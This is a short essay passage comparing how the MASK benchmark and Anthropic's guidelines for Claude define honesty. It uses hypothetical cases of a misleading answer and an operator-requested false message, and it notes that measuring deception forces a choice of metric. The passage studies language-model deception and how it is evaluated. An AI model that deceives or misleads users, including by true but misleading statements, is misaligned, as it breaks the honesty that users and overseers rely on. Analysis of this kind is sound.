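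Mary's true but misleading answer about her ex-boyfriend would be a violation under either definition, although MASK wouldn't count it as a lie. Anthropic's document also says that its honesty rules apply whatever an operator instructs, so Claude should refuse to recite the false message in ROLE.

Both documents use ordinary words such as "deliberately" and "intentionally", which is reasonable for an instruction. Parents can tell a child not to deceive people without defining deception exactly, and a language model has learned how people use the word from a vast number of examples. The difficulty of defining these words returns when the company checks whether the model obeys, because it has to choose a measure.
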